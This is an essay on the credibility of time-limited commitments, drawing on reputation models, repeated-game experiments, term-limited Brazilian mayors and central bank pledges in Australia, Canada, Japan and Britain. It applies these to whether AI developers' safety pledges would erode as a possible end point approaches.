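
Barro was surprised that expected inflation stays at 2% in the last four years while the bank's reputation improves. People grow more confident that the bank is committed, but they also know that an uncommitted bank becomes more likely to inflate as the end approaches, and the two effects cancel out. A committed bank delivers zero inflation to people who expect 2%, so it loses 8 a year, as much as if it had never promised anything. Forecasters will overestimate inflation year after year and look foolish, although they are only allowing for the possibility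 of a large inflation surprise. By the same logic, growing distrust of a safety pledge near its end would not show that the developer had done anything wrong.

The 5% in this example is arbitrary, and Rogoff objects that models of this kind take people's initial beliefs as given even though the results depend heavily on them. He also cites work by John Vickers in which the trustworthy bank dislikes inflation more than most and is free to choose its policy. Such a bank may push inflation below zero for a while to prove its type, accepting losses that the other type would not accept. An uncommitted bank then reveals itself early and has no reputation to exploit later.

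### What people do in repeated games

Experimenters usually study finite horizons with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When they play a known number of rounds, backward induction implies that they should defect from the first. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined earlier experiments with a new one to find out whether people learn to defect from the start.

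The earlier data came from five experiments with 340 participants. For the new experiment, Embrey and colleagues had students at New York University play 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly chosen partner. Each game lasted either four or eight rounds, and its payoffs made cooperation either easy or difficult. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation rose with experience to nearly 90%, while last-round cooperation almost disappeared. In the difficult four-round version, first-round cooperation soon fell to about 20%.

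The number of rounds mattered mainly because it changed how much players could gain from cooperating. Embrey and colleagues calculated how sure a player must be that a partner will cooperate until betrayed for cooperation to be worth the risk. This threshold is about 85% in the difficult four-round game, 19% in the easy eight-round game, and about 40% in both the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game. First-round cooperation was much the same in the two games with the 40% threshold, mostly between 40% and 60%. If players had cooperated only because backward induction over eight rounds was too hard for them, the eight-round game should have produced more cooperation than the four-round game.

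Cooperation still unravelled, though slowly. Most players learned to cooperate up to some round and defect after it. In the easy eight-round game, the most common round for the first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. When Embrey and colleagues simulated a thousand games of that version with a learning model fitted to each participant, first-round cooperation stayed above 80%, but fourth-round cooperation fell to about 20%.

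To observe a longer period directly, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017, *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*) recruited 113 people online for sessions on twenty consecutive weekdays. The 94 who completed the experiment each played up to 400 ten-round games with anonymous partners. For about a week, players defected in progressively earlier rounds, and then this shift stopped. The overall cooperation rate never fell below 84%.

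Mao and colleagues attribute this to a minority of stubborn cooperators. About 40% of the players almost never defected first, although they earned clearly less than the others from the second day on. The rest learned how common such partners were and cooperated until the last two or three rounds. In a simulation with no stubborn cooperators, defection spread back to the first round. With 40%, it stopped spreading near the end and stayed there for 4,000 games. About 10% were needed to keep it from reaching the first round.

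This is close to what Kreps and Wilson's model predicts, in which a minority that keeps its word gives everyone else a reason to do so until late in the game. However, the two experiments do not fully agree. When Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative players from their simulations, unravelling sped up only modestly. The game in Mao's experiment was easier, since by Embrey's formula a player needed only 11% confidence in a partner. Mao's players could also guess that they would meet the same people again over the month.

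The students' experience is another reason for care in applying these results to safety pledges. In the easy eight-round game, cooperation lasted six rounds when the students were new to it, but only four or five by the end of the session, because they had learned about endings by going through twenty or thirty of them. A company that will soon no longer need trust would be in that position for the first time, and might keep its promises longer than a practised player would.

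Evidence from actual monetary policy is less direct. King and Lu used professional forecasters' inflation forecasts to infer what type of policymaker the United States had. They conclude that policymakers lacked commitment before 1980 but had it afterwards, and that the gradual change in their reputation is central to explaining inflation. This supports the idea that people learn a central bank's type from its conduct, but it doesn't test what happens in a known last period.

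### Mayors in their last term

Politicians with term limits face a known last period. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used audits of local governments in Brazil to compare mayors who could run for re-election with mayors who could not. Those who could run misappropriated 27% less of the money under their control.

From 2000, Brazilian mayors could run for a second consecutive term, and in 2003 the federal government began to audit how municipalities spent federal money. These reforms allowed Ferraz and Finan to compare first-term and second-term mayors using audits from the 2001–2004 term. The average municipality received about $2 million in federal transfers, and a second-term mayor stole roughly $55,000 more of it than a first-term mayor. Mayors could return to office after sitting out a term, but only 12% of the second-term group won in 2008, so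 for most of them the second term was in effect the last period.

Less corrupt towns might also be more likely to change mayors. To check, Ferraz and Finan compared towns where the sitting mayor had barely won in 2000 with towns where the mayor had barely lost, and the difference remained. They could not completely rule out that mayors learn to steal over time, but the difference also remained when they compared mayors with equal political experience.

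Strict backward induction would predict no difference between the terms, because voters would know that every mayor steals in the second term and would have no reason to reward honesty in the first. Ferraz and Finan explain the difference with a model much like Kreps and Wilson's, in which some politicians are honest and a corrupt one imitates them to win re-election. A corrupt mayor behaves honestly in the first term only if the amount on offer is smaller than the discounted value of a second term, and so will take a large enough bribe even when the last period is years away.

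First-term and second-term mayors behaved almost alike in towns with local media or a public prosecutor. They also differed little in violations that voters were unlikely to notice. The prospect of re-election restrained mayors only in matters that voters could see, and being in a final term mattered much less where someone else was watching.

### Do AI developers have a last period?

In these models, the last period is the last time that someone who makes a promise benefits from other people's trust. The date in a safety pledge usually doesn't mark that point. A developer that promises to suspend training until January will want people to believe its pledges in February, so breaking the promise in its final week would still damage its reputation. A developer would have a last period only if there were a date after which it no longer needed anyone to believe it.

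A developer might foresee such a date if it expected a decisive lead, an advantage so large that rivals could not catch up and governments could no longer constrain it. Automated research could have a similar effect, because researchers' threat to resign over a broken promise is strongest while the company depends on them to build its next model. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People who believe the company will then no longer need their trust can reason backwards from that month.

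How early the promise would begin to erode depends on how often outsiders can check whether the company is keeping its word. Suppose they hold the 5% belief from the inflation example and can check once a quarter. At the start of 2027, five quarters would remain through March 2028, so the promise would already be eroding. If they could check every month, fifteen periods would remain, and the promise would hold fully until the end of October 2027. Kreps and Wilson show more generally that when the same span of time is divided into more rounds with proportionally smaller stakes, competitors stay out until almost the last instant. Regular reports on a safeguard's progress could therefore strengthen a deliver-by promise more than a single announcement on the due date, if outsiders could verify them.

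The target date may not mark a last period, since companies miss research targets. Even a developer with an automated researcher would still need chips, electricity, paying customers and government permission. Suppliers, customers and governments could each make later dealings depend on how the company had treated earlier promises.

Rogoff made a similar case about central bankers. He thought a known last period was "seldom plausible" for them. A governor who cares about the country will consider how a breach would affect the next governor's credibility. One who only wants to raise money by printing it probably works in a country where officials have no fixed terms. Similarly, when executives leave, the company keeps its name and its shareholders still own it.

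Rogoff also shows that a bank that cares only slightly about what happens after its term can keep inflation very low in the early years, if the term is long enough. In its last year, it can credibly promise inflation a little below 4%, because breaking the promise would hurt it later. In the year before, it can credibly promise a slightly lower rate, because a breach would also lose it the small benefit of that last-year promise. This adds to the possible penalty in the year before that, and so on back to the start of the term. A developer that expected to have only a slight need for others after 2028 could be in a similar position.

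But continuing relationships protect a safety pledge only if the people in them notice a breach and care about it. A business that pays for a coding assistant may renew its contract even if the developer broke a promise about model security, just as Brazilian voters did not punish violations they could not see. Investors might even welcome a breach that brought a product out sooner. Staff and governments are more likely to react, but automated research would weaken the staff's influence over the company.

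On balance, the argument for a known last period is weak, because no date reliably marks when a developer will stop needing trust. March 2028 is better understood as roughly the time when some people may think that point has become more likely.

### When nobody knows which period is the last

An uncertain end changes the result completely. If the game has a fixed chance of ending after each period, the bank treats that chance as a further reason to discount the future, as Barro notes. Write $h$ for the chance of ending. The promise can then hold if

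$$\delta\,(1 - h) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the bank's promise of zero inflation is credible as long as $h$, the chance that the game ends in any given year, is no higher than about 47%. At 40%, the game lasts only two and a half years on average, but the promise is still credible even without a committed type. If the game is instead certain to end after ten years, the promise fails from the first year, because everyone knows that the bank will gain nothing from being trusted after the final year, and the promise unravels backwards from there.

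People seem to recognise the difference a known end makes. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do in prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed end and with an indefinite one. The players' expectations were generally accurate, and they expected play to unfold differently in the two games.

For an AI developer, the chance that the current period is the last will probably change over time. It might rise as an expected breakthrough approaches and fall if the breakthrough doesn't come. Later periods must still add up to at least one for the promise to hold, but each is now weighted by the chance of reaching it. Suppose a developer sees a 70% chance that success in the coming year will free it from needing anyone's trust, but expects to need that trust for ten more years if it fails. Ignoring discounting, the later years add up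 to 0.3 × 10, or 3, and the promise can hold. At a 95% chance of success, they add up to 0.5, and the developer gains by breaking the promise. If everyone could foresee that the chance would reach 95% by a particular date, they could reason backwards from that date, and the promise would unravel as if the end were certain.

Outsiders may not see that moment coming, since a developer knows more than they do about its unreleased models and the pace of its research. They may put the chance of an end at 10% a year when the company puts it at 95%. Confidence then doesn't decline gradually, because outsiders have no date to reason back from, and people go on relying on the pledge until the company breaks it.

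## Australia's promise to hold a bond yield until 2024

In March 2020, as the pandemic closed borders and businesses, the Reserve Bank of Australia promised to hold the yield on three-year government bonds at about 0.25%. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it today and keeps it until the government repays it. Three-year rates influence the cost of much Australian lending, so a low yield would make mortgages and business loans cheaper. Bond investors could judge the promise daily, because their own trading helped set the yield. The bank abandoned the target on 2 November 2021, almost two and a half years before its final date.

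### How a three-year target acquired a date

Philip Lowe, governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, announced the yield target on 19 March 2020, along with a cut in the cash rate, the bank's overnight policy rate, to 0.25%. Lowe (2020) said the bank would buy bonds "in whatever quantities are necessary". He expected the yield target to end once Australia was making progress towards full employment and the 2–3% inflation target, and before any increase in the cash rate. The yield fell from 0.58% to 0.34% by the close of trading that day, according to the bank's *Review of the Yield Target* (June 2022).

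At first the target had no fixed end. It applied to the bond closest to three years from maturity, which in March 2020 was the one due in April 2023. In September 2020 the bank said it would switch to the April 2024 bond, and it did so on 21 October. Because no bond matured between those two dates, the switch lengthened the commitment from two and a half years to three and a half. On 3 November 2020 the bank cut both the cash rate and the yield target to 0.10% and said it did not expect to raise the cash rate for at least three years. In February 2021 it changed that guidance to "2024 at the earliest".

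On 6 July 2021 the board decided to keep the April 2024 bond as its target rather than move to the next one, due in November 2024. From then on the target was a promise to hold the yield until a fixed date, so the period it covered shrank as time passed. The target lasted four more months.

### Why the target became expensive to defend

A yield target amounts to a forecast of the cash rate. An investor with money to put away for several years can buy a government bond or lend the money overnight, again and again, at roughly the cash rate. The two should pay about the same, so

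$$\text{bond yield} \approx \text{average cash rate expected until the bond matures} + \text{premium},$$

where the premium compensates investors for the risk of tying up their money. As long as investors expected the cash rate to stay at 0.10% until 2024, they were content to hold the April 2024 bond at 0.10%, and the bank seldom had to buy any.

Suppose that in October 2021, with two and a half years left on the bond, investors expect the cash rate to stay at 0.10% for one more year and then average 1% for a year and a half. Lending overnight would earn them 1.6% in total, or 0.64% a year, while the bond at its target yield would earn a total of 0.25%. Bondholders would want to sell to the central bank, which would overpay by about $13.5 million for every $1 billion of bonds it bought. They would risk little by selling, because if the cash rate stayed at 0.10%, they would earn about as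 much from lending overnight as from holding the bond.

In *The Narrow Channel of Quantitative Easing*, Lucca and Wright (2022) used a small model to show how much of a bond issue a central bank must buy to hold its yield target. When investors expect the next short-term rate to equal the target, the bank has to buy only 1.4% of the issue. When they expect a rate 0.4 percentage points above the target, it has to buy half, and only investors with a strong preference for that bond keep their holdings. At 0.9 points above, those investors sell too, and the bank has to buy the whole issue. Lucca and Wright chose these numbers to illustrate the stages of the Australian episode and did not estimate them from data.

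The bank's actual purchases came in bursts, in Australian dollars:

| When the bank bought | Yield target | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to May 2020 | 0.25% | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| August to early September 2020 | 0.25% | $12 billion | $19 billion |
| November to early December 2020 | 0.10% | $9 billion | $28 billion |
| Late February 2021 | 0.10% | $7 billion | $35 billion |
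| 22 October 2021 | 0.10% | $1 billion | $36 billion |

By the end of the yield target, the Reserve Bank of Australia owned about 60% of the April 2024 bond, whose yield it was trying to hold down. The bank's review estimates that buying $1 billion of the bond lowered its yield by about 0.01 percentage points, and that the effect faded within a few days. In February and March 2021 the bank also raised the fee it charged traders to borrow the bond, from 0.25% to 0.5% and then to 1% for a time. Traders who expect a bond's price to fall borrow it, sell it and hope to buy it back for less, so the higher fee made betting against the target more expensive.

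### Market prices as a daily measure of credibility

Because the bank was holding down the target bond's yield, investors' belief in the promise is better judged by the gap between that yield and similar rates that the bank did not fix. One of these was the overnight indexed swap rate, the fixed rate that traders will exchange for whatever the cash rate turns out to be over a given period. In 2020 the three-year swap rate stayed mostly at or below the target. It rose above the target in late February and early March 2021, as vaccines and a large American stimulus package improved the outlook.

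Markets were pricing in possible increases in the cash rate from late 2022. In a speech on 10 March, *The Recovery, Investment and Monetary Policy*, Lowe (2021) said the bank did not share that expectation and was not considering removing the target. The three-year yield briefly dipped to 0.087%, the Gulf Times reported, and then settled near 0.10%, so by that measure the speech had worked. But the gap between the bond yield and the swap rate had already widened, and many banks and companies borrow at rates linked to swaps. Lucca and Wright calculate that the bond's yield averaged about 0.2 percentage points below the swap rate from October 2020 to October 2021.

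The November 2024 bond matured only seven months after the target bond, yet from the spring of 2021 the prices of the two together implied that interest rates would jump by about 1.5 percentage points around April 2024. Hardly anyone can have expected such a jump, so the price of the April 2024 bond probably no longer reflected investors' forecasts. Lucca and Wright also compared Australia with New Zealand, which had no yield target, and found that the target stopped influencing Australian swap rates once it diverged from the cash rate that markets expected. The promise had supported the bank's guidance while investors agreed with it, but stopped doing so when they began to disagree.

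These prices can still mislead. In September 2021 the target bond yielded about 0.01%, well below the target, because a new wave of the virus had brought lockdowns and investors wanted safe assets. The bank abandoned the target less than two months later. Swap rates also include a premium for risk, so we cannot convert the gap directly into a probability that the promise will fail. Even so, about eight months before the target ended, the gap reflected serious doubts among investors. Outsiders have no comparable price for most AI safety pledges, so they cannot measure distrust of a pledge as it builds up.

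### Silence before the announcement

Yields rose around the world in October 2021 as investors came to expect higher inflation, and the yield on the April 2024 bond climbed to almost 0.20%. On 19 October the bank raised its lending fee again, and on 22 October it bought $1 billion of the bond, which brought the yield down to 0.13%.

On Wednesday 27 October, official figures showed inflation of 3% over the year and underlying inflation, which leaves out unusually large price changes, of 2.1%. The yield reached 0.21%. The bank normally announced its bond purchases at 11:15 am, but on Thursday and Friday it made no offer to buy the target bond at that time. Traders concluded that it was giving up the target. The yield rose from 0.24% at 11:15 am on Thursday to 0.77% at Friday's close.

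The board met the following Tuesday, 2 November, and ended the target. In the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Today's Monetary Policy Decision*, Lowe said he had to choose between waiting a few days for the board and defending a target that was losing credibility. To keep the yield at 0.10%, he said, the bank would have had to buy every bond investors could still trade, and trading would have stopped. The board later endorsed his decision, partly because buying bonds in those last days would have signalled support for a target it was about to drop. It also conceded that it should have discussed beforehand what to do if the target's credibility collapsed quickly.

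Three-year swap rates hardly moved between the inflation figures and the board's announcement, while the target bond's yield rose by about 0.4 percentage points. Investors had already revised their view of the cash rate, and only the yield that the bank had been holding down had yet to adjust.

### The bank's own verdict

The 2022 review credits the target and the bank's other measures with lowering borrowing costs when the bank feared very high unemployment. Advertised three-year fixed mortgage rates fell by about 0.9 percentage points after a cash rate cut of 0.65 points, an unusually large response. Fixed-rate loans reached nearly 45% of new housing lending. The review cannot separate the target's contribution from that of the other measures, which included $188 billion of cheap three-year loans to banks. It estimates the eventual cost of the target's bond purchases at $1–2 billion.

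The review also identifies three occasions when the bank could have chosen differently. It could have kept the April 2023 bond as its target in September 2020, treated the market pressure of early 2021 as a reason to review the target, or ended the target in July 2021. Senior staff discussed this last option at the time and recognised that an early exit would avoid a forced one. But the bank was still far short of its goals, and the board wanted insurance in case the pandemic worsened again. The review's most plausible alternative is an exit earlier in 2021, when the yield was at or below target and the bank could have ended the target without having to defend it in the market.

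The review finds that the disorderly exit did "some" damage to the bank's reputation, but it leaves open how much credibility the bank lost. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA’s Approach to Forward Guidance*, from later in 2022, is harsher about the accompanying statements on the cash rate, calling the reputational damage considerable. Lowe had always described these statements as forecasts that depended on the economy. When a journalist called them a pledge in February 2021, he replied, "I haven't pledged anything". But many Australians remembered only the 2024 date, not the conditions, and saw a broken promise when the bank raised the cash rate in May 2022.

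It also explains why the bank did not spell out the uncertainty more fully. The board considered doing so but feared it would make the message less clear and weaken the policy. The board also wanted its guidance to match the date of the yield target, because shortening the guidance would have undermined the target. The guidance and the target therefore made each other harder to revise.

Both reviews favour shorter commitments. Any future yield target should cover a period short enough for the bank to be very confident of keeping it, and should apply to one named bond rather than move on to a new one. Guidance should usually depend on a few simple conditions rather than dates. The bank's separate bond purchase programme supports this advice. The bank committed to it in short phases, explained in advance what would influence each decision, and wound it down in early 2022 without much trouble.

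### A Canadian promise with its condition in the headline

Canada had tried a more modest commitment eleven years earlier. On 21 April 2009 the Bank of Canada (2009) cut its policy rate to 0.25%, which it considered the lowest workable level, and committed to hold it there until the end of June 2010, "conditional on the outlook for inflation". The announcement included those words in both its headline and its text. To back the commitment, the bank offered six- and twelve-month loans at rates in line with its policy rate. It did not expect inflation to return to its 2% target until the third quarter of 2011.

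The recovery came sooner. The Bank of Canada (2010) still repeated the commitment in March 2010, but Currency Thoughts' *Bank of Canada Releases Less Dovish Statement* (2010) noted that a speech by Governor Mark Carney on 25 March helped prepare investors for a change. On 20 April the Bank of Canada left the rate at 0.25% and withdrew the commitment. It now expected core inflation, which excludes the most volatile prices, to stay near 2%, and the economy to grow by 3.7% in 2010, up from 2.5% in its forecast a year earlier. Markets then expected an increase at the next meeting, according to *Bank of Canada maintains interest rates* (2010), a note from CREA, Canada's real estate association. On 1 June the Bank of Canada (2010) raised the rate to 0.5%, 29 days before the original end date.

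The Canadian bank's stated condition let it end its commitment without contradicting it, and the bank restated that condition whenever it restated its date. Lowe had also described an exit in March 2020, but that escape clause received less attention over time. By early 2021 the Australian bank was discussing in public only whether to keep the April 2024 bond or move to a later one, and most investors took the target as a strong commitment until that bond matured. The Canadian bank also withdrew its promise six weeks before acting against it, whereas the Australian bank stopped defending its target several days before announcing that the target had ended.

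Canada's promise also differed from Australia's in ways that may have mattered more than the condition. It ran for 14 months, while Australia's final promise ran for three and a half years from when the Reserve Bank adopted the April 2024 bond. By 20 April 2010, only the 1 June decision remained in the promised period, so withdrawing the commitment let the Bank of Canada raise its rate one meeting early. The Bank of Canada also had no bond price to defend, so market rates could rise gradually as opinion changed, whereas in Australia pressure built up while the central bank held the yield fixed.

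Carney later said in a speech that the commitment had worked because it was exceptional, explicit and backed by a trusted inflation target, and he argued that conditional guidance can resolve time inconsistency in extraordinary times (Bank of Canada, 2012). The temptation here is the reverse of the one in the inflation example. A bank that cannot cut its rate any further promises to keep it low, people borrow and spend, and the bank then prefers to raise it early to control inflation. Canada's condition did little to restrain that temptation, since it released the bank just when inflation became a reason to raise rates. It did more to keep the bank from breaking its word than to stop it from raising rates early. Carney was also judging his own promise, and the smooth exit does not show how much the date itself had influenced borrowers.

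### Whether Australia's case was an endgame

The April 2024 deadline had little to do with the collapse of the Australian target. For a given cash rate, holding down a bond's yield becomes cheaper as the bond nears maturity. If the cash rate were 1% with three months left, the bank would overpay by about $2.3 million for every $1 billion of bonds, compared with $13.5 million in the earlier example. The promise also had a terminal condition, because investors knew that the bank would still set the cash rate to meet its inflation target after the promise ended.

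The improved economic outlook accounts for most of what happened. In February 2021 the bank forecast underlying inflation of 1.75% and unemployment of 5.25% for mid-2023. By November it forecast inflation of 2.5% and unemployment of 4% for the end of 2023. Without that change, the bank would have had little reason to consider raising the cash rate earlier, and investors would have had little reason to sell bonds.

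The Reserve Bank of Australia could have kept its promise, because a central bank creates the money it spends and so could have bought every April 2024 bond on offer. A large enough penalty for stopping would presumably have made it continue. It stopped because continuing would have cost more and achieved almost nothing, since lending rates had already risen with rates in the swap market. Households and firms had also taken out their cheap loans by then, so the promise had already delivered much of its benefit. This fits the pattern of time inconsistency, although the bank was tempted to break its promise only because the economy recovered faster than it had expected.

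A smaller endgame did take place, but its last day depended on when investors expected the cash rate to rise, not on the bond's maturity date. Lowe had said from the start that the target would end before the cash rate rose, so investors who expected an increase in 2023 had to expect the target to end before then. That gave each of them a reason to sell while the bank was still buying. As they came to expect an earlier increase, they also expected the target to end sooner, and by the last Friday of October many expected it to end at the next board meeting.

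## Japan's two-year inflation deadline and Britain's 7% unemployment threshold

The Reserve Bank of Australia promised something within its control, since it could always buy more bonds. Two promises made in 2013 depended on outcomes that a central bank can only influence. In April the Bank of Japan promised to reach 2% inflation in about two years. In August the Bank of England said it would not consider raising its interest rate until unemployment had fallen to 7%. Japanese inflation took nine years to pass 2%, apart from a jump caused by a tax increase in 2014. British unemployment fell below 7% in about six months, though the Bank had expected this to take about three years.

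### Japan's receding deadline

Inflation in Japan had hovered around zero since the mid-1990s. The Bank of Japan adopted a 2% target in January 2013 under pressure from the new prime minister, Shinzo Abe, and against the wishes of its own governor, according to *The Impact of Regime Change on the Influence of the Central Bank's Inflation Forecasts* (Hattori, Kong and colleagues, 2021). The next governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, added the deadline on 4 April, along with a vast programme of bond purchases. In its *Introduction of the "Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing"* (2013), the bank pledged to reach 2% "at the earliest possible time, with a time horizon of about two years". A Bank of Japan speech in May 2013 called this "a strong and clear commitment".

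The plan worked better if people believed it, so doubts about the promise made it harder to keep. With interest rates near zero, expected inflation of 2% would lower the real interest rate to about −2% and encourage spending. Firms that expect 2% inflation are also more willing to raise prices and wages.

The bank moved its date for reaching 2% inflation six times and then removed it on 27 April 2018, as Central Banking's *BoJ drops timeframe for achieving inflation target* reported. Japan's fiscal year begins in April, so fiscal 2016 ended in March 2017. The last column shows the time to the end of the stated period.

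| Date given for 2% inflation | Announced | Replaced | Time left when replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| In about two years | April 2013 | April 2015 | none |
| First half of fiscal 2016 | April 2015 | October 2015 | 11 months |
| Second half of fiscal 2016 | October 2015 | January 2016 | 14 months |
| First half of fiscal 2017 | January 2016 | April 2016 | 17 months |
| Fiscal 2017 | April 2016 | November 2016 | 17 months |
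| Fiscal 2018 | November 2016 | July 2017 | 20 months |
| Fiscal 2019 | July 2017 | April 2018, with no new date | 23 months |

After the first deadline, the bank dropped every later date at least 11 months before it fell due. By July 2017 the end of the stated period was 32 months away, further off than in April 2013. Models of a known last period are of little use for a deadline that never gets close. The early changes have an innocent explanation, since the bank reviewed its forecasts every quarter and could hardly keep publishing a date it no longer believed. But they also meant that after 2015 the bank never had to account for a missed deadline on any particular day.

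### What happened to expectations

The programme raised expected inflation at first. Shintani and Soma (2020), in *The Effects of QQE on Long-run Inflation Expectations in Japan*, found that professional forecasters' long-run expectations had been below zero and rose significantly after the April easing. Raising the target to 2% in January had not had that effect, so the higher target alone seems to have done little.

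Fukuda and Soma (2025), in *The Evolution of Inflation Expectations in Japan*, followed about 40 forecasters over a longer period. They removed the part of each inflation forecast that reflected the business cycle or supply shocks and called the remainder the forecasters' anchor. The anchor for medium-term inflation rose above 1% after April 2013 but never reached 2%, and it kept falling after 2016.

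Inflation expectations had begun to fall before the bank first postponed its deadline. According to a Bank of Japan staff study, *Supplementary Paper Series for the "Comprehensive Assessment" (1)* (Nishino, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2016), oil prices fell from the summer of 2014, inflation fell with them, and expectations followed. In January 2015 The Japan Times reported that Kuroda had effectively admitted the bank might miss the deadline. By September 2016 the bank had concluded that expectations had risen, levelled off and recently weakened, according to the Tokyo Foundation's summary of its assessment.

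Six weeks later the bank moved the date to fiscal 2018, as Flynn reported in *BoJ delays inflation deadline for fourth time as growth disappoints*. Consumer prices were then 0.5% lower than a year earlier. DW's *Bank of Japan scraps inflation target* (2016) pointed out that the new date fell after Kuroda's term ended in April 2018. Kuroda stayed for a second term, and the bank had kept trying to raise inflation, with a negative interest rate in January 2016 and a target for ten-year bond yields that September. Both facts weaken the suspicion that he was leaving the deadline to a successor, as a governor in a last term might well prefer to do.

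MNI, a financial news service, considered the date meaningless by the time the bank removed it, because it had been postponed so many times. The board was forecasting 1.8% inflation for both fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2020, according to the Reuters reporters Kihara and White. According to the Oman Observer's *BoJ drops inflation timeframe, but says target unchanged* (2018), Kuroda insisted that the commitment was "unchanged" and that the bank could still reach 2% by the old date.

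ING's *BoJ tweaks its statement* (2018) suggests another motive for removing the date. Kuroda had linked the end of the easing to reaching 2% inflation in 2019, and investors had begun to wonder whether the bank was preparing to stop then. They were treating the deadline for reaching 2% as the date the easing would end, and removing it left them without a date to expect. Two months later, The Japan Times (2018) published an opinion piece claiming that very few people believed inflation would reach a stable 2% in the foreseeable future.

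### Whether the missed dates weakened the target

Hattori and his colleagues compared the bank's forecasts with those of private economists. Once the bank had a target, its inflation forecasts jumped, and its forecasts for two years ahead stayed close to 2%. Its inflation forecasts also became less accurate relative to private ones, although its growth forecasts did not. Private forecasters appear to have noticed, because they discounted the upward shift when making their own predictions.

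Economists call a central bank's forecast "Delphic", after the Greek oracle, and a commitment "Odyssean", after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast. Hattori and colleagues argue that the Bank of Japan's inflation forecasts had become partly Odyssean. When the bank forecast 2%, it was stating what it intended as well as what it thought likely, and outsiders adjusted for the difference. They could believe the bank wanted 2% inflation and still doubt it could achieve it.

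The discount began when the target was adopted, which suggests that doubts about the bank's power came before any disappointment over deadlines. Its size is less certain. An earlier version of the study, *The effects of a central bank's inflation forecasts on private sector forecasts* (Hattori, Kong and colleagues, 2016), found no clear fall in the influence of the bank's forecasts for the following year after allowing for the 2008 financial crisis. *The evolution of inflation expectations in Japan* (Hattori and Yetman, 2017) found that forecasters' long-run anchors rose and came to matter more, but still much less than in Canada or the United States.

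Fukuda and Soma come closest to blaming the missed dates. They argue that forecasters stopped treating 2% as realistic once it became clear that the bank would not reach it in the medium term. But the bank missed its dates because inflation was low, so missed dates and low inflation always occurred together. Anyone who expected recent inflation to continue would have lowered their expectations even without a deadline. In a talk published by Brookings (2016), Kuroda said that expectations in Japan were still largely backward-looking.

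Later events fit that explanation. Inflation passed 2% in April 2022 and briefly exceeded 4% around the following New Year, because energy and food prices had surged worldwide and the yen had fallen. Forecasters' short-term anchor, close to zero in 2021, rose above 2% with no deadline in force. The medium-term anchor rose back only to about its 2014–15 level. Watanabe (2026), in *Japan's Missing Inflation Anchor*, concludes that the old expectation of zero inflation has largely disappeared but that an expectation of 2% has not replaced it.

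The Bank of Japan did better with a promise about its own conduct. In September 2016 it promised to keep easing for a while after inflation reached 2%, as Kobayashi explains in *Deflationary Expectation Caused by Future Concerns*. It ended its unconventional policies in March 2024, almost two years after inflation passed the target.

### Britain's threshold

The Bank of England tied its pledge to unemployment instead of a date. In August 2013, with unemployment at 7.8% and inflation at nearly 3%, its rate-setting committee intended to keep its interest rate at 0.5% at least until unemployment fell to 7%. The committee argued in *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) that linking the rate to the state of the economy would be clearer than naming a period.

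The commitment had three escape clauses, which the Bank called knockouts. The Bank of England (2013) said the guidance would lapse if

- the committee thought inflation was more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher in 18 to 24 months;
- people's medium-term inflation expectations were no longer well enough anchored;
- the Bank's financial stability committee judged that low rates posed a serious threat that regulators could not contain.

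The Bank itself would decide whether any of these had happened.

The Bank called 7% a threshold and expressly denied that it was a trigger, so nothing would follow automatically when unemployment reached it. In a letter to the finance minister, Governor Mark Carney described it as a "way station" at which the committee would reassess the economy. Carney (2013) added that the Bank was not promising low rates for any particular period. The Bank had in effect promised not to raise rates while unemployment was above 7%, but it left open what it would do once unemployment fell below that level.

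The committee chose unemployment partly because it didn't know how fast productivity would recover. Suppose output grows by 3%. If output per worker rises by 2%, firms need only about 1% more staff. If it doesn't rise at all, they need 3% more. In a workforce of 30 million, the difference is about 600,000 jobs. If productivity recovered, unemployment would fall slowly and interest rates could stay low for longer. Carney's letter also acknowledged that productivity might stay weak and unemployment might fall quickly.

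The committee had thought unemployment was as likely to reach 7% after the third quarter of 2016 as before it. But the economy grew faster than expected, productivity barely improved, and almost half a million more people found work within months. Unemployment was 7.6% in the three months to September 2013 and had fallen to 7.1% in the three months to November.

On 12 February 2014, before unemployment reached 7%, the Bank of England announced new guidance. It saw room for further recovery before a rate rise, and it expected any rises to be gradual and to stop well below the pre-crisis average of 5%. The Bank's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) estimated that the economy could still produce about 1–1.5% more without strain. Roughly half of this slack came from unemployment, which the Bank thought could fall to 6–6.5% without pushing up inflation. Inflation had already returned to 2%.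 Unemployment was therefore nearing the threshold for a reassessment well before the Bank saw a case for raising rates.

Unemployment fell to 6.9% in the three months to February, so the old guidance no longer applied. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report May 2014* records little market reaction to the change. By then investors had known for two months what would replace the guidance, whereas Australian bondholders had to guess what would follow the yield target. In *Carney's forward guidance replaced by traditional policymaking*, the economist George Buckley wrote that the Bank had replaced a conditional commitment with its traditional practice of judging all the economic news as it comes in, which he called guidance "in the true sense of the word". The Bank did not raise its rate until November 2017, more than a year after cutting it to 0.25%.

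### What the British public heard

In August 2013, City A.M. presented the threshold as a date under the headline *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*. Ten months later, members of parliament on the Treasury Committee asked Carney where people had got the idea of 2016. He replied that the Bank had published its best estimate of the path of unemployment, "and we were obviously wrong". When committee member Pat McFadden suggested that there had therefore been a date, Carney answered, "No, there was a forecast" (*Oral evidence*, 2014).

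Other people expected interest rates to rise as soon as unemployment reached 7%. YouGov, the polling company, describes the February changes as an attempt to calm that worry. Both groups misread the guidance, giving it a simple meaning that the Bank had tried to avoid.

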